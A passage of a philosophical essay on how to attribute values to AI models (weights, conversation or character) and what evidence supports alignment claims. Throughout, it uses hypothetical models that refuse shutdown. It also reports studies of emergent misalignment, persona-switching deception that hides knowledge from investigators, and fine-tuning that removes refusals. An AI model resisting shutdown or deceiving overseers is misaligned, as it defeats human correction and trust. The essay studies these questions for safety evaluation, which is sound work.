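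This is hard to reconcile with his argument about the sorcerer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. An unpacked duplicate of the glass is disposed to break when struck, so if duplicates share their dispositions, the packed glass must have that disposition too. Other philosophers save the simple analysis by treating finks as exceptions too, and *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) finds that no account based on conditionals yet handles every counterexample satisfactorily. These philosophers disagree about how to define a glass's disposition, but none of them responds to an unbroken glass by attributing its fragility to a collection of glasses instead.

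### How much is enough?

A concrete block might survive every fall except one onto a particular corner, at exactly the right angle and force. If we tested it with that fall, the block would count as fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass might survive only that fall. *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) raises five further problems for conditional analyses, including weak spots like the block's, which philosophers call Achilles' heels. Another is that one glass can be more fragile than another, whereas a conditional is simply true or false.

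Their solution is to count cases. An object is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a "suitable proportion" of possible falls, each specified in detail (for example, a fall of one metre onto a surface of a certain hardness). The proportion needn't be a majority, so a person can be disposed to become violent in the evening even if they would do so on only about a third of evenings.

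But it is hard to say what proportion is suitable. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* describes a glass that would break in 70% of falls but in under 1% of all possible situations, since in most of them it is on a shelf or in careful hands. If the threshold can lie almost anywhere between 0 and 100%, it tells us very little. Vetter's *Dispositions without Conditionals* therefore drops the stimulus and identifies fragility with being able to break easily. Fragile things break in only a few of all possible cases, but in more than sturdy things do. This account fits talkativeness, which needs no particular prompting, but it makes dispositions with a specific stimulus, such as sneezing near flowers, harder to describe.

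Both accounts have to compare infinite sets of cases. Counting doesn't help, because the points between 1 and 2 metres on a line can be paired off exactly with the points between 2 and 100 metres. To say that the second stretch is 98 times as large, we need a measure such as length. Manley and Wasserman look to physics for a suitable measure of possible situations but doubt that they have found one. Vetter suggests using a finite sample of cases that is as varied as possible. Suppose Ann gets angry whenever someone shouts at her and never otherwise, while Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout, stare or politely ask her to wait. They might get angry in roughly the same proportion of cases, but Vetter counts Betty as more irascible because more kinds of situation set her off.

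The choice of weights can make a large difference. Suppose a vase always breaks when it falls on stone and never when it falls on carpet. It breaks in 50% of falls if we weight the two floors equally, but in 10% if we use the frequencies in a house where nine falls in ten are onto carpet. If we used the frequencies in the owner's house, the vase would become more fragile when its owner moved to a house with stone floors, and two identical vases in different houses would differ in fragility. So if identical objects have the same dispositions, we must apply the same weights to both vases and choose those weights to suit our purposes in calling things fragile.

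In case B, a model always accepts shutdown in some contexts and never in others. Its 90% acceptance rate also depends on how we weight the contexts. If we gave half the total weight to the contexts where it never accepts, the rate would be 50%, even though its answer in each context would be the same.

### Dispositions that involve chance

The bent coin from the first section might have a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Philosophers call such a chance a propensity when they regard it as a property of the coin, or of the coin together with the way somebody tosses it. The coin has this propensity on every toss, even when it lands tails.

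Chance causes trouble for Manley and Wasserman's formula. Vetter imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in any fall, however we specify the fall. On a strict reading, the object *would* break in 0% of cases, because in each case it might not break, so the formula implies that it isn't fragile at all. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, every plate is a little like this, because there is a tiny chance that its particles will fly off sideways.

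One solution is to count the kinds of fall in which the object would *probably* break. Vetter prefers to treat each complete course of events as a separate case, so that the object simply breaks in 99% of them. This needs one threshold instead of two, and Vetter says that anyone defending the two-level version would have to show what its extra structure explains.

Ordinary words like "fragile" may not need two levels, but the shutdown example shows that a description of a model's values does. Vetter's method gives 90% both to a model in case A, where every answer is left to chance, and to a model in case B, where none is. The two-level version distinguishes them, and we need to tell them apart to predict whether a model will repeat its answer when the same context comes up again.

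### One disposition, many displays

A house of cards shows its fragility by collapsing and a wine glass by shattering. A fragile old chair may split when somebody moves it to a room with a different temperature. Philosophers call dispositions like this "multi-track", an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to work including Gilbert Ryle's in 1949. (Most metaphysicians accept multi-track dispositions, though a few insist that each pair of stimulus and response is a separate disposition.)

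Electric charge shows how one constant property can produce very different behaviour in different circumstances. The force on an electron depends on how large another charge is and how far away it is, and halving the distance makes the force four times as strong. The electron's own charge is the same in every position, and we need that constant charge to explain why the forces differ.

Something should link a set of responses, though, for them to count as a single disposition. A single law links all the electron's responses, and a weak structure links the ways a glass can break. If a model in case B refuses shutdown in contexts that have nothing in common, and for no common reason, it would be better to attribute many separate dispositions to it than one multi-track disposition, though one model would still have all of them.

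### What has the disposition, and what it consists in

When we say that something has a property, we can distinguish the bearer, the thing that has the property, from the content, what we claim about that thing. The content of "This glass is fragile" includes a distribution, because the claim is about how the glass would behave across many possible falls. But the bearer is one glass, not the distribution, which can't be fragile because it can't be dropped. By contrast, the bearer of "A tenth of this batch is cracked" is the batch, and no individual glass is a tenth cracked.

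A defender of the point view can accept that a value is a distribution of behaviour and still attribute it to a single model. One weight vector fixes the probability of every answer in every context, so those probabilities are facts about that vector, even though someone else has to decide how much each context counts. Those who think values belong to a distribution of behaviours are right that one answer rarely reveals a value, and that we need to know how a model would answer in many contexts and over many samples. But this doesn't show that the value belongs to the answers rather than the model.

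In case A, each model has a propensity to accept shutdown. In case B, each model has a disposition to accept in some contexts and refuse in others. The 90% figure describes something like the batch only in case C, where training produces two kinds of model.

### Do similar objects matter?

Lewis assumes that exact duplicates subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. If somebody smashed every other glass from the production line, the remaining one would be just as fragile as before. By the same reasoning, two identical copies of a network have the same dispositions when they run in the same way, whatever other networks the training recipe might have produced.

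Philosophers often explain an object's dispositions by what that same object does in nearby possible worlds. Vetter keeps a glass's molecular structure fixed, even down to a slight crack, and varies only circumstances such as its position and packing. A network with slightly different weights has a different structure, so its behaviour doesn't help determine the original network's dispositions.

A thing can also be disposed to change. Glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, and this works only if the joint is already disposed to respond to annealing. Similarly, if a few steps of harmful fine-tuning would stop a model from accepting shutdown, that susceptibility is one of the model's own dispositions.

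The principle about duplicates has exceptions. A city's vulnerability to attack depends partly on defences outside its borders. A key can no longer open a front door once the owner changes the lock, although defenders of the principle answer that the key only ever had a disposition to open locks of a certain type. Lewis discusses Willie, a weakling and pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother, and insists that the disposition is the brother's. In all these examples, the outside object would take part in what happens, whereas the other models that a training run might have produced have no part in this model's answers.

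The philosopher W. V. Quine had an idea that gives similar objects a larger role. *Natural Kinds and Dispositions* (Rooij and Schulz, 2021) presents it as the claim that a thing has a disposition if and only if it belongs to a natural kind whose members show the relevant behaviour. We might call an unlit drop of petrol flammable because petrol burns. This works well for petrol because drops of it are so alike. It would work badly in case C if we treated all the products of one training recipe as a kind, because we would have to say that a model that never accepts shutdown is disposed to accept it. If the kind were instead all networks with the same weights, its members would be duplicates, and we would be relying on Lewis's principle again.

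Comparison does affect which words we use. For Vetter, a thing counts as fragile if it breaks easily enough compared with other things. Similarly, we call a person tall by comparison with other people, even though their height doesn't depend on anyone else's.

### Wanting as a disposition

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's influential 1984 account of desire. To want something is to be disposed to do whatever would tend to achieve it if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to do whatever would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief, along with your others, were true. For example, someone who wants coffee and wrongly believes that the café is on the left will turn left, and still counts as wanting coffee.

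A desire on this account is a multi-track disposition, because it leads to different actions when combined with different beliefs. But it is hard to test for a desire without assuming something about the person's beliefs. Someone who turns left might want to reach a café and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid the café and believe it is on the right. If the café is actually on the right, we could show both people an accurate map, and the first would then turn right while the second would still turn left. But this assumes they believe the map. The problem resembles the trade-off between goals and mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann described. A model that accepts shutdown might want to obey, or it might want to keep running and believe that the off switch doesn't work.

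Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply Stalnaker's account to "language agents", which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals. One agent in a simulated town had the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. It invited all the residents, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have beliefs and desires on this account. They reach the same conclusion from interpretationism, which also depends on patterns of behaviour. In this example, the beliefs and desires belong to the whole agent, including its files. If we connected the same language model to a file with a different goal, the new agent wouldn't be a duplicate of the first and could have different desires.

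Eric Schwitzgebel (2002) argues that to believe something is to have a set of dispositions to act, to think and to have conscious experiences. Suppose an engineer sincerely says that a bridge is safe and would bet money on it, but feels afraid whenever she approaches it and always takes a longer route. She has some of the dispositions of a person who believes the bridge is safe and lacks others. Schwitzgebel treats her as an in-between case and thinks we shouldn't insist that she either believes it or doesn't. Owens (2014) defends a similar view of desires and character traits.

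Even if we knew everything about how the engineer would act, think and feel, "she believes it" would still be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, much as counting every hair on a man's head might not settle whether he is bald. A model that accepts shutdown from its developers but argues with everybody else may be an in-between case of wanting to accept it. If so, more tests would tell us more about the pattern, but there would be no further fact about what the model "really" wants. It would still be one model with that pattern. Schwitzgebel's account also implies that a system without conscious experiences could be at most an in-between believer, however consistently it behaved.

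Representationalists reject all these accounts. In their view, a belief or desire is a state inside the head that represents something and helps to cause behaviour. The pattern of behaviour is only a sign of that state, as spots are a sign of measles. Suppose a spy behaves exactly like a loyal official for forty years while waiting for an order that never comes. A dispositionalist can reply that the spy would behave differently if the order came. But the representationalist can then imagine a spy who would freeze on receiving it, and whose disloyalty would not show in any circumstances. If we think this spy is still disloyal, there must be more to loyalty than behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Owens could still appeal to the spy's private thoughts and feelings, but a defender of Stalnaker's account would have less to appeal to.

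Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote an estimate by Schwitzgebel that most philosophers of mind are probably representationalists about belief. If representationalism is also right about values, two networks with the same policy might have different values because they reach their answers by different internal steps, and we would have to examine those steps as well as the answers. But representationalists and their opponents disagree about what a value is, not about what has it, since an internal state is also a state of one particular thing. Similarly, some philosophers identify a glass's fragility with its molecular structure, and others with the more general property of having some structure that would make it break if struck, but on both views the glass is what is fragile.

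### A similar debate about human character

Psychologists have also argued about whether people have traits such as honesty or extraversion. In 1968, Walter Mischel reviewed studies that measured the same people's behaviour in different situations. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) reports that the correlations were no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation, so knowing who talked most at a party is a weak guide to who will talk most in a seminar. Many psychologists concluded that traits don't exist and that the situation largely determines what people do.

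*Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* (Fleeson, 2001) reports three studies that followed people through two to three weeks of everyday life. In studies of this kind, participants rate how extraverted, agreeable or conscientious they are being at that moment, several times a day, on a scale from 1 to 7. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. One person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people, and about as much as the person's emotions did.

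However, the averages were stable. When Fleeson compared people's averages for one week with their averages for another, the correlation was typically about 0.9.

Simple arithmetic can reconcile the two findings. Suppose that people's behaviour on any two occasions has a correlation *r*, and that we average *k* occasions from each of two weeks. The correlation between the weekly averages is then

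$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If *r* is 0.3 and people report their behaviour three times a day for a week, *k* is 21 and the correlation between weekly averages is 6.3/7, or 0.9. Averaging over a week cancels out most of the variation between occasions but preserves the differences between people. The same value of *r* implies that 70% of the variation in single acts is within people and 30% is between them. So we should expect a low correlation between single acts if people have stable averages and vary widely around them.

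Fleeson concludes that both sides were right, and that we can think of a personality as a distribution of behaviours. Each distribution belongs to one person, so we don't have to say that a population has the personality, or that somebody who is quiet in seminars and loud at parties is two people.

A stable average is limited evidence of a disposition, because two ordinary weeks contain much the same mixture of work, meals and conversation. A person's average could change a lot in a week of war or prison. Two people with the same average can also behave differently. One might be moderately talkative everywhere, while the other is silent with strangers and very talkative with friends. Fleeson found that how much people vary is itself a stable difference between them, and that for extraversion it partly reflects how strongly they react to features of the situation. Someone's average may therefore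 be little help in predicting what they will do next, because we often need to know how they respond to the situation they are about to enter.

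## Which thing has the values: the weights, the conversation or the character?

People who use a chatbot encounter its weights only through a conversation with a character, which has a name and a manner. The same weights can present other characters to other people. So even if a value is a disposition of a single thing, we still have to say whether that thing is the weights, the conversation or the character. Much of the debate starts from interpretationism, according to which a system has a desire if attributing that desire to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Goldstein and Lederman, for example, use interpretationism as their guide in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025).

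### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, argued that some patterns are real, in answer to the worry that desires which predict behaviour "well enough" are merely a convenience for the observer. On his test, as Keeling and Street explain in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, a pattern exists in some data if it gives us a more efficient description of the data than the "bit map", which lists every detail.

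Their example is the glider in John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. A glider is a group of five live cells that has the same shape after four steps but is one square further along a diagonal. To find out where it will be after 400 steps on a grid of a million cells, we could update all million cells 400 times. Or we could predict that it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal, which is right unless it hits something. Gliders aren't in the rules and no cell ever moves, but the glider is a real feature of the grid.

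We can apply the same test to shutdown. Recording a model's answers to 1,000 shutdown requests takes 1,000 bits, one for each yes or no. In case A, where the model accepts each request with probability 0.9, the best possible code shortens the list to about 469 bits on average. In case B, where the model always refuses in 10% of contexts, listing the 100 refusals takes about 464 bits, which is hardly better. But if the model refuses exactly those requests that come from strangers, one short sentence can replace the list. An interpretationist then has much stronger grounds for attributing a desire to the model, such as a desire to obey the people in charge.

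In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. For example, "it wants the room to be at 20°C" predicts a thermostat's behaviour very well. An interpretationist can reply that "it turns the heating on below 20°C" predicts it equally well, so attributing a desire to the thermostat adds nothing. Keeling and Street make a similar concession about a model that produces a few pirate clichés when a user types "You are a pirate". This reply works for the easy cases, but it doesn't draw a sharp line between systems that have desires and systems that don't.

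### When small changes break the pattern

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, worry that language models' behaviour doesn't show enough of a pattern. A slightly different question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see a model as pursuing one goal by many means. They call this instability "potentially the most serious threat" to attributing beliefs and desires to language models, and sketch two replies.

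One answer is that each session produces a separate agent. If you ask for poetry on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to beat you and has no interest in poetry. Chess is hard, so the agent's desire to win helps to explain its moves, even if nothing wanted to win on Monday.

Another possibility is that one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variety in a model's behaviour. A model that praises a policy to its supporters and condemns it to its opponents may be telling each group what it wants to hear. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the model's contradictions would then be evidence that it lies, not that it has no beliefs.

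These replies lead to different predictions. Suppose a model takes position A in 70% of sessions and position B in the rest. If each session has an agent with a settled view, two differently worded questions in one session should get the same position every time. Two questions in different sessions should get the same position only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The model might agree with itself within a session only because its earlier answer is in the transcript, but that is consistent with treating the session as one agent, since the transcript is part of what makes it one. Contradictions within a session would count against this view. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, report an extreme example of such a contradiction. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised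 and said it was correct.

If the model's real aim is to please the user, its answers should change with signs of what the user wants and stay the same under changes that no user cares about. Relabelling the options in a survey changes many answers from smaller open models, so this aim can't explain all of their instability. It better explains why a model will argue either side of a debate on request. But almost any helpful act could count as pleasing the user, so researchers would need to say in advance what a model with this aim would do, for example when a user asks for harsh criticism.

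If the model is lying, it should also represent the same facts internally whichever answer it gives. Some researchers report that models distinguish true statements from false ones internally. Goldstein and Levinstein mention these reports, but Levinstein and Herrmann have argued elsewhere that the studies are flawed.

Programs that write software on their own are some of the best evidence of sustained goals, because they break a task into steps, test their work and revise plans that fail. Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate to attribute desires to them, because the user supplies the goal, each session starts without memories, and training, system prompt and user may push in different directions. The first reason seems weak, since an employee who takes on a manager's goal still has that goal. The lack of memory suggests short-lived agents rather than no agents, and it doesn't apply to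 programs that keep notes between sessions. The competing influences matter more, and Goldstein and Levinstein propose testing whether a model's strategy in a game survives changes to the prompt.

### A virtual entity in each conversation

Chalmers's view is close to the idea that each session is a separate agent. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, describes four candidates for what we talk to: the model, a copy of it running on particular hardware, a virtual copy, and the thread, which is the series of messages in one conversation. Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread. This fits the way people talk about chatbots. When someone says a chatbot remembers their name, the name is in their own thread and not in anyone else's.

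Several machines may process one conversation thread, but that doesn't make the entity the user is talking to unreal. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* uses the example of Amazon's online shopping cart. Computers around the world run the cart, but a customer still has one cart and can put things in it. The essay also distinguishes virtual entities from fictional ones. A chatbot responds to what its user has just written, whereas Frodo can't respond to a reader.

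Chalmers says that these entities have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire for something if we can interpret its behaviour as expressing a desire for it. Interpretationists define desire itself this way, but Chalmers does not claim that real desires need nothing more. People who disagree about machine minds can therefore agree that a chess-playing thread has a quasi-desire to win. In response to the problem of instability, he says that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for a model to have many quasi-beliefs, even if it has none on subjects where it keeps contradicting itself.

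Congdon complains that this sidesteps the interesting question of whether there is any experience behind the words. That omission is a gap in an account of minds, but a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes doesn't require experience.

For values, a bigger problem is that threads are so alike. If a million threads all refuse to help build a bomb, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if their quasi-desires were unconnected. The threads agree because they share the same weights, and perhaps a system prompt. Each thread could still have its own quasi-desire, as identical twins each have their own desires, but we need to know about the weights to predict what the next thread will do.

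### Is the character an illusion?

Jonathan Birch (2025) argues that the companion who seems to be present throughout a conversation is an illusion. In a passage that Keeling and Street quote, he points out that each step in a conversation is a separate processing event. A data centre in Vancouver might handle one message, and others in Virginia and Texas the next two, with only the text connecting the steps. He allows that a single step might involve momentary mental states, but thinks no lasting mind links the steps. Users imagine one, much as people who watch a film of moving triangles see characters with goals.

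Birch adds that many models contain separate sub-networks and direct each query to the most relevant one. But these models usually choose sub-networks again for every token, and the choice is part of the function that a single weight vector computes. So the routing doesn't divide a conversation between several models.

Keeling and Street reply that it makes no difference which copy of a model continues a conversation, because the copies have the same dispositions. A doctor who takes over a patient would be a continuation of the previous doctor if they had identical memories and dispositions, but not if they had only the notes. Companies sometimes switch between different models during a conversation, and Keeling and Street think the character can survive this too if the new model is similar enough to carry it on.

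Whether or not a model has a lasting mind, Birch's argument does little to show that it has no lasting tendencies. Copies of the same weights will tend to accept or refuse shutdown at the same rate whether they run in Vancouver or in Texas.

Keeling and Street argue that characters are real by comparing a chatbot with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. We can predict the game by attributing desires to the queen, but we can predict it at least as well from what Roberta wants and how she thinks the queen would behave. This also lets us predict what happens when the players stop to argue about the rules. Adding minds for the queen and the bard explains nothing that the players' minds don't already explain, so the queen has no mind of her own.

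They think nothing in a chatbot corresponds to Roberta, because the network shows little sign of a coherent psychology apart from its character. Marks and colleagues left out the usual chat formatting when they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats. The model continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, and didn't write a poem.

The user isn't inventing the character either, because the chatbot's answers can prove a prediction about it wrong. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball, Wilson. If his brother joined him on the island, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson wants, because nothing the ball does could prove either of them wrong. Keeling and Street conclude that the chatbot's character plausibly has beliefs and desires, and that it exists in the exchange between user and model.

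Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, offers a rival account based on make-believe. People can play along with a fiction without being fooled, so this account doesn't imply that users are mistaken. But it still has to explain why some predictions about the fictional character come true and others don't.

The volleyball argument is a convincing objection to the idea that users invent everything, but it may be better evidence that the weights have the values than that the conversation does. Two people who correctly predict that a chatbot will refuse a request are usually in different conversations, so they have found a pattern that those conversations share. Keeling and Street accept that training gives the default assistant much of its psychology, but they call a character "merely potential" until some conversation brings it out. That may be right about minds, but a disposition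 exists before anything triggers it, as a glass is fragile before anybody drops it.

### One network, many roles

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe chatbots as playing roles and point out that one model can play many. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic develop this idea into the persona selection model. During pretraining, a network learns to predict text by and about real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and so learns to simulate them. Later training selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do with characters in a story.

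This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model harmful in unrelated ways. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a network starts with a 98% probability that the Assistant is honest and a 2% probability that it is malicious. Suppose also that an honest assistant writes insecure code unprompted 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one example of insecure code raises the probability of malice to about 51%, and a second raises it to 98%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it equally often, and the probability would have stayed at 2%. In experiments, adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the broad misalignment.

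Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that training only updates probabilities in this way. They also don't know whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goals. At one extreme, the network could be like an alien actor with goals of its own, which might one day drop the role. At the other, it could be like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

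One of their experiments counts against the purest version of the operating-system view. In the text given to the model, a user promises to flip a coin. On heads, the Assistant will work out a dice probability, and on tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water. The text stops after "it came up". Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the same network before this later training was typically close to 50/50. The user was still speaking at that point, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing. Either the network has preferences of its own or the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes.

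Another of their examples shows how a system could deceive people without playing a dishonest character. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever somebody asks about those Games. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, and Alice is never asked, so an investigator who examined only the characters would find both of them honest.

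More reinforcement learning could make cases like this more common. Networks have learned to play chess at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a persona. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* asks what will happen when reinforcement learning uses more computation than pretraining. Marks and colleagues saw no sign that their account became less useful during 2025, when reinforcement learning grew a lot, but they think that could change.

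### Several agents in one network

A single network might also contain several agents at once. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, on the assumption that it favours the outcomes it makes likely. They combine subagents *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ into one agent *P* by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of a weight β, and rescaling:

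$$P(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Here the weights β add up to 1, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The value of an outcome to a subagent is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. Their central definition says that a subagent is "compositional" if it does at least as well on average under the combined distribution as under its own:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_i]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

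Suppose a model accepts shutdown with probability 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. With two equally weighted subagents, the combined odds are the square root of the product of the two subagents' odds. So the model could consist of one subagent with odds of 81 to 1 in favour of accepting and an indifferent one with odds of 1 to 1. The indifferent subagent loses nothing by joining, but the other's average value falls from −0.07 to −0.45, so the pair isn't compositional.

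The same model could equally consist of a subagent with odds of 729 to 1 in favour of accepting and another with odds of 9 to 1 against. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be split into as many different subagents as we like. This makes it too easy to find subagents, much as Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it is too easy to find goals that fit a policy. So the fact that a model's behaviour splits neatly into a willing part and a rebellious part is no evidence that the network contains either. Lee and colleagues say that their subagents need not match any identifiable circuit or persona. To show that a network contains several agents, researchers would have to find separate mechanisms that push its behaviour in different directions.

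### Points, distributions and characters

The table shows whether each candidate supports the point view, the distributional view or neither.

| What has the values | View it supports |
|---|---|
| A network with one aim behind all its conversations | Point view |
| A separate agent or virtual entity in each conversation | Neither |
| A character that arises between user and model | Neither |
| Nothing that lasts, because the character is an illusion | Neither |
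| The Assistant, as a persona that training selects | Neither, strictly, but close to the point view if the same persona nearly always appears |
| Subagents within one network | Point view, with the values divided between parts of the network |

Attributing values to the weights, the conversation or the character doesn't require a distributional view. A conversation or a character is one particular thing, just as a weight vector is. Lee and colleagues define an agent as a distribution, but one network in one context is enough to determine that distribution.

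A distribution is relevant when one network can present several characters. Suppose that 90% of a model's conversations produce a character that always accepts shutdown and 10% produce one that never does. The weights fix those proportions, so the proportions are a fact about a single weight vector. But calling them that vector's values would be misleading. A library with nine pacifist books and one pro-war book isn't itself 90% pacifist. A network can likewise produce a distribution of characters that have values without holding any of those values itself.

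If training makes the same character appear in practically every conversation, "the model values honesty" and "its character values honesty" predict nearly the same behaviour. But they lead to different explanations when a jailbreak makes the model start lying. Keeling and Street suggest that such a sudden change may replace one character with another, in which case the honest character never became dishonest. Someone who attributes values to the weights can't give this explanation, because the jailbreak doesn't change the weights. They have to say that the model was only ever disposed to be honest in some contexts.

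## What must an alignment claim specify, and what evidence supports it?

A developer who says that a model is aligned could be talking about a training recipe, one set of weights, or later versions of those weights. The developer could also mean either that the model usually behaves well or that it always does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended". This leaves open whether the model must always behave well, because people call a car reliable even if it breaks down once in ten years.

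### Five claims in one sentence

Nottingham quotes two definitions from Joe Carlsmith that distinguish the strictest readings of an alignment claim. A system is "practically aligned" if it shows no misaligned behaviour "on any of the inputs it will in fact receive", and "fully aligned" if it shows none on "any inputs compatible with basic physical conditions of our universe". Suppose a model resists shutdown only when its context contains one particular string of 20 random letters. If the model never receives that string, it is practically aligned but not fully aligned. There are about 2 × 10^28 such strings, so nobody would find that one by trial and error.

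Most claims about alignment are weaker than either of these, and some are about other models altogether.

| Claim | Distribution it needs | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe: this training usually yields aligned models | Training runs with different seeds | Repeat the training and compare the models |
| Average: these weights usually behave well in expected use | Contexts, weighted by how common they will be, and sampled answers | A random sample of realistic uses |
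| Practical: they behave well on every input they will in fact receive | All the inputs of the model's working life | Estimates of rare failures, then monitoring during use |
| Full: they behave well on every possible input | None, since one bad input refutes it | A search for bad inputs, or a proof from the weights |
| Descendants: models made from these weights will behave well too | The changes people will make to the weights | Make such changes and test the results |

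Full alignment implies practical alignment, which implies good average behaviour over the same uses, but the reverse implications don't hold. The recipe and descendant claims are about other weight vectors, so they need separate evidence. Even a fully aligned model could have badly behaved descendants, given how little harmful fine-tuning it took to stop Llama 2 from refusing harmful requests.

The three shutdown cases differ here too. In case C, the developer can truthfully say that the recipe usually yields models that accept shutdown, and still deploy the one that never does. A model in case B satisfies the practical claim if it happens to encounter only contexts in which it accepts shutdown. A model in case A will probably fail the claim within seven requests, because the chance that it accepts all seven is only 48%.

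Sampling causes a further difficulty for the full claim, because a language model ordinarily gives every possible token some probability, so almost any input has a tiny chance of producing a bad answer. The claim therefore needs a threshold, such as one bad answer in a billion. It must also specify what counts as a bad answer, and which system prompt, tools and safeguards are used with the weights. A testable claim might be: "With our standard system prompt, these weights will refuse fewer than one in 1,000 of the authorised shutdown requests that customers send this year."

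### What clean test results can show

Suppose a tester draws *n* uses independently from expected use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

where the approximation works for large *n*. With 3,000 clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. That may be good enough for the average claim. But a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses, so it falls far short of the practical claim. For 95% confidence that 10 million uses have at least a 95% chance of containing no failure at all, the tester would need about 580 million clean tests.

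The same formula applies to training runs, which are much more expensive. If three runs all turn out good, it is still plausible that up to 63% of runs are bad, and published studies of seeds often use only three seeds.

A Bayesian can put a probability on the practical claim, but the answer depends heavily on the prior. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the next *m* uses are all clean after *n* clean tests is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For 3,000 tests and 10 million uses, that is 0.03%. If the Bayesian instead starts with a 50% probability that the failure rate is exactly zero, and spreads the rest evenly over the other rates, the same 3,000 tests raise that 50% to 99.97%. So at this scale, nearly all the support for practical alignment has to come from an independent reason to think that the model never fails, such as an understanding of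 how it works.

These calculations also assume 3,000 independent tests. If the tester sampled 100 answers to each of 30 prompts, and the model's behaviour depended only on the prompt, as in case B, only 30 of the tests would be independent. The bound would then be 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

The tests also have to resemble use. If every kind of context is at most ten times as common in use as in the test, the bound on the failure rate rises at most tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. If the test left out some kind of context, there is no bound for that kind. If that kind makes up 1% of uses, the model could fail in all of them, or 100,000 times in 10 million uses, and a larger test with the same omission wouldn't have ruled this out.

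### Estimating failures too rare to see

A tester can learn more from each query by estimating the probability that the model would produce a harmful behaviour, even if it didn't do so in any sample. Erik Jones and colleagues did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For a specific harmful answer, a tester can calculate this probability from the probabilities of its tokens, without having to sample the answer.

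Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability of a harmful answer among a set of queries grows predictably with the number of queries, because its logarithm follows a power law. For example, suppose the highest probability is 10^−10 among 100 queries and 10^−8 among 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a fifth, from 10 to 8. If it shrinks by a fifth with every further tenfold increase, it will be about 6.4 for 10,000 queries, 5.1 for 100,000 and 4.1 for a million. A developer who tested 1,000 queries could therefore expect the worst query in a million to produce the harmful answer about once in 12,500 attempts. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power.

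The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, which isn't true when someone is trying to find a jailbreak.

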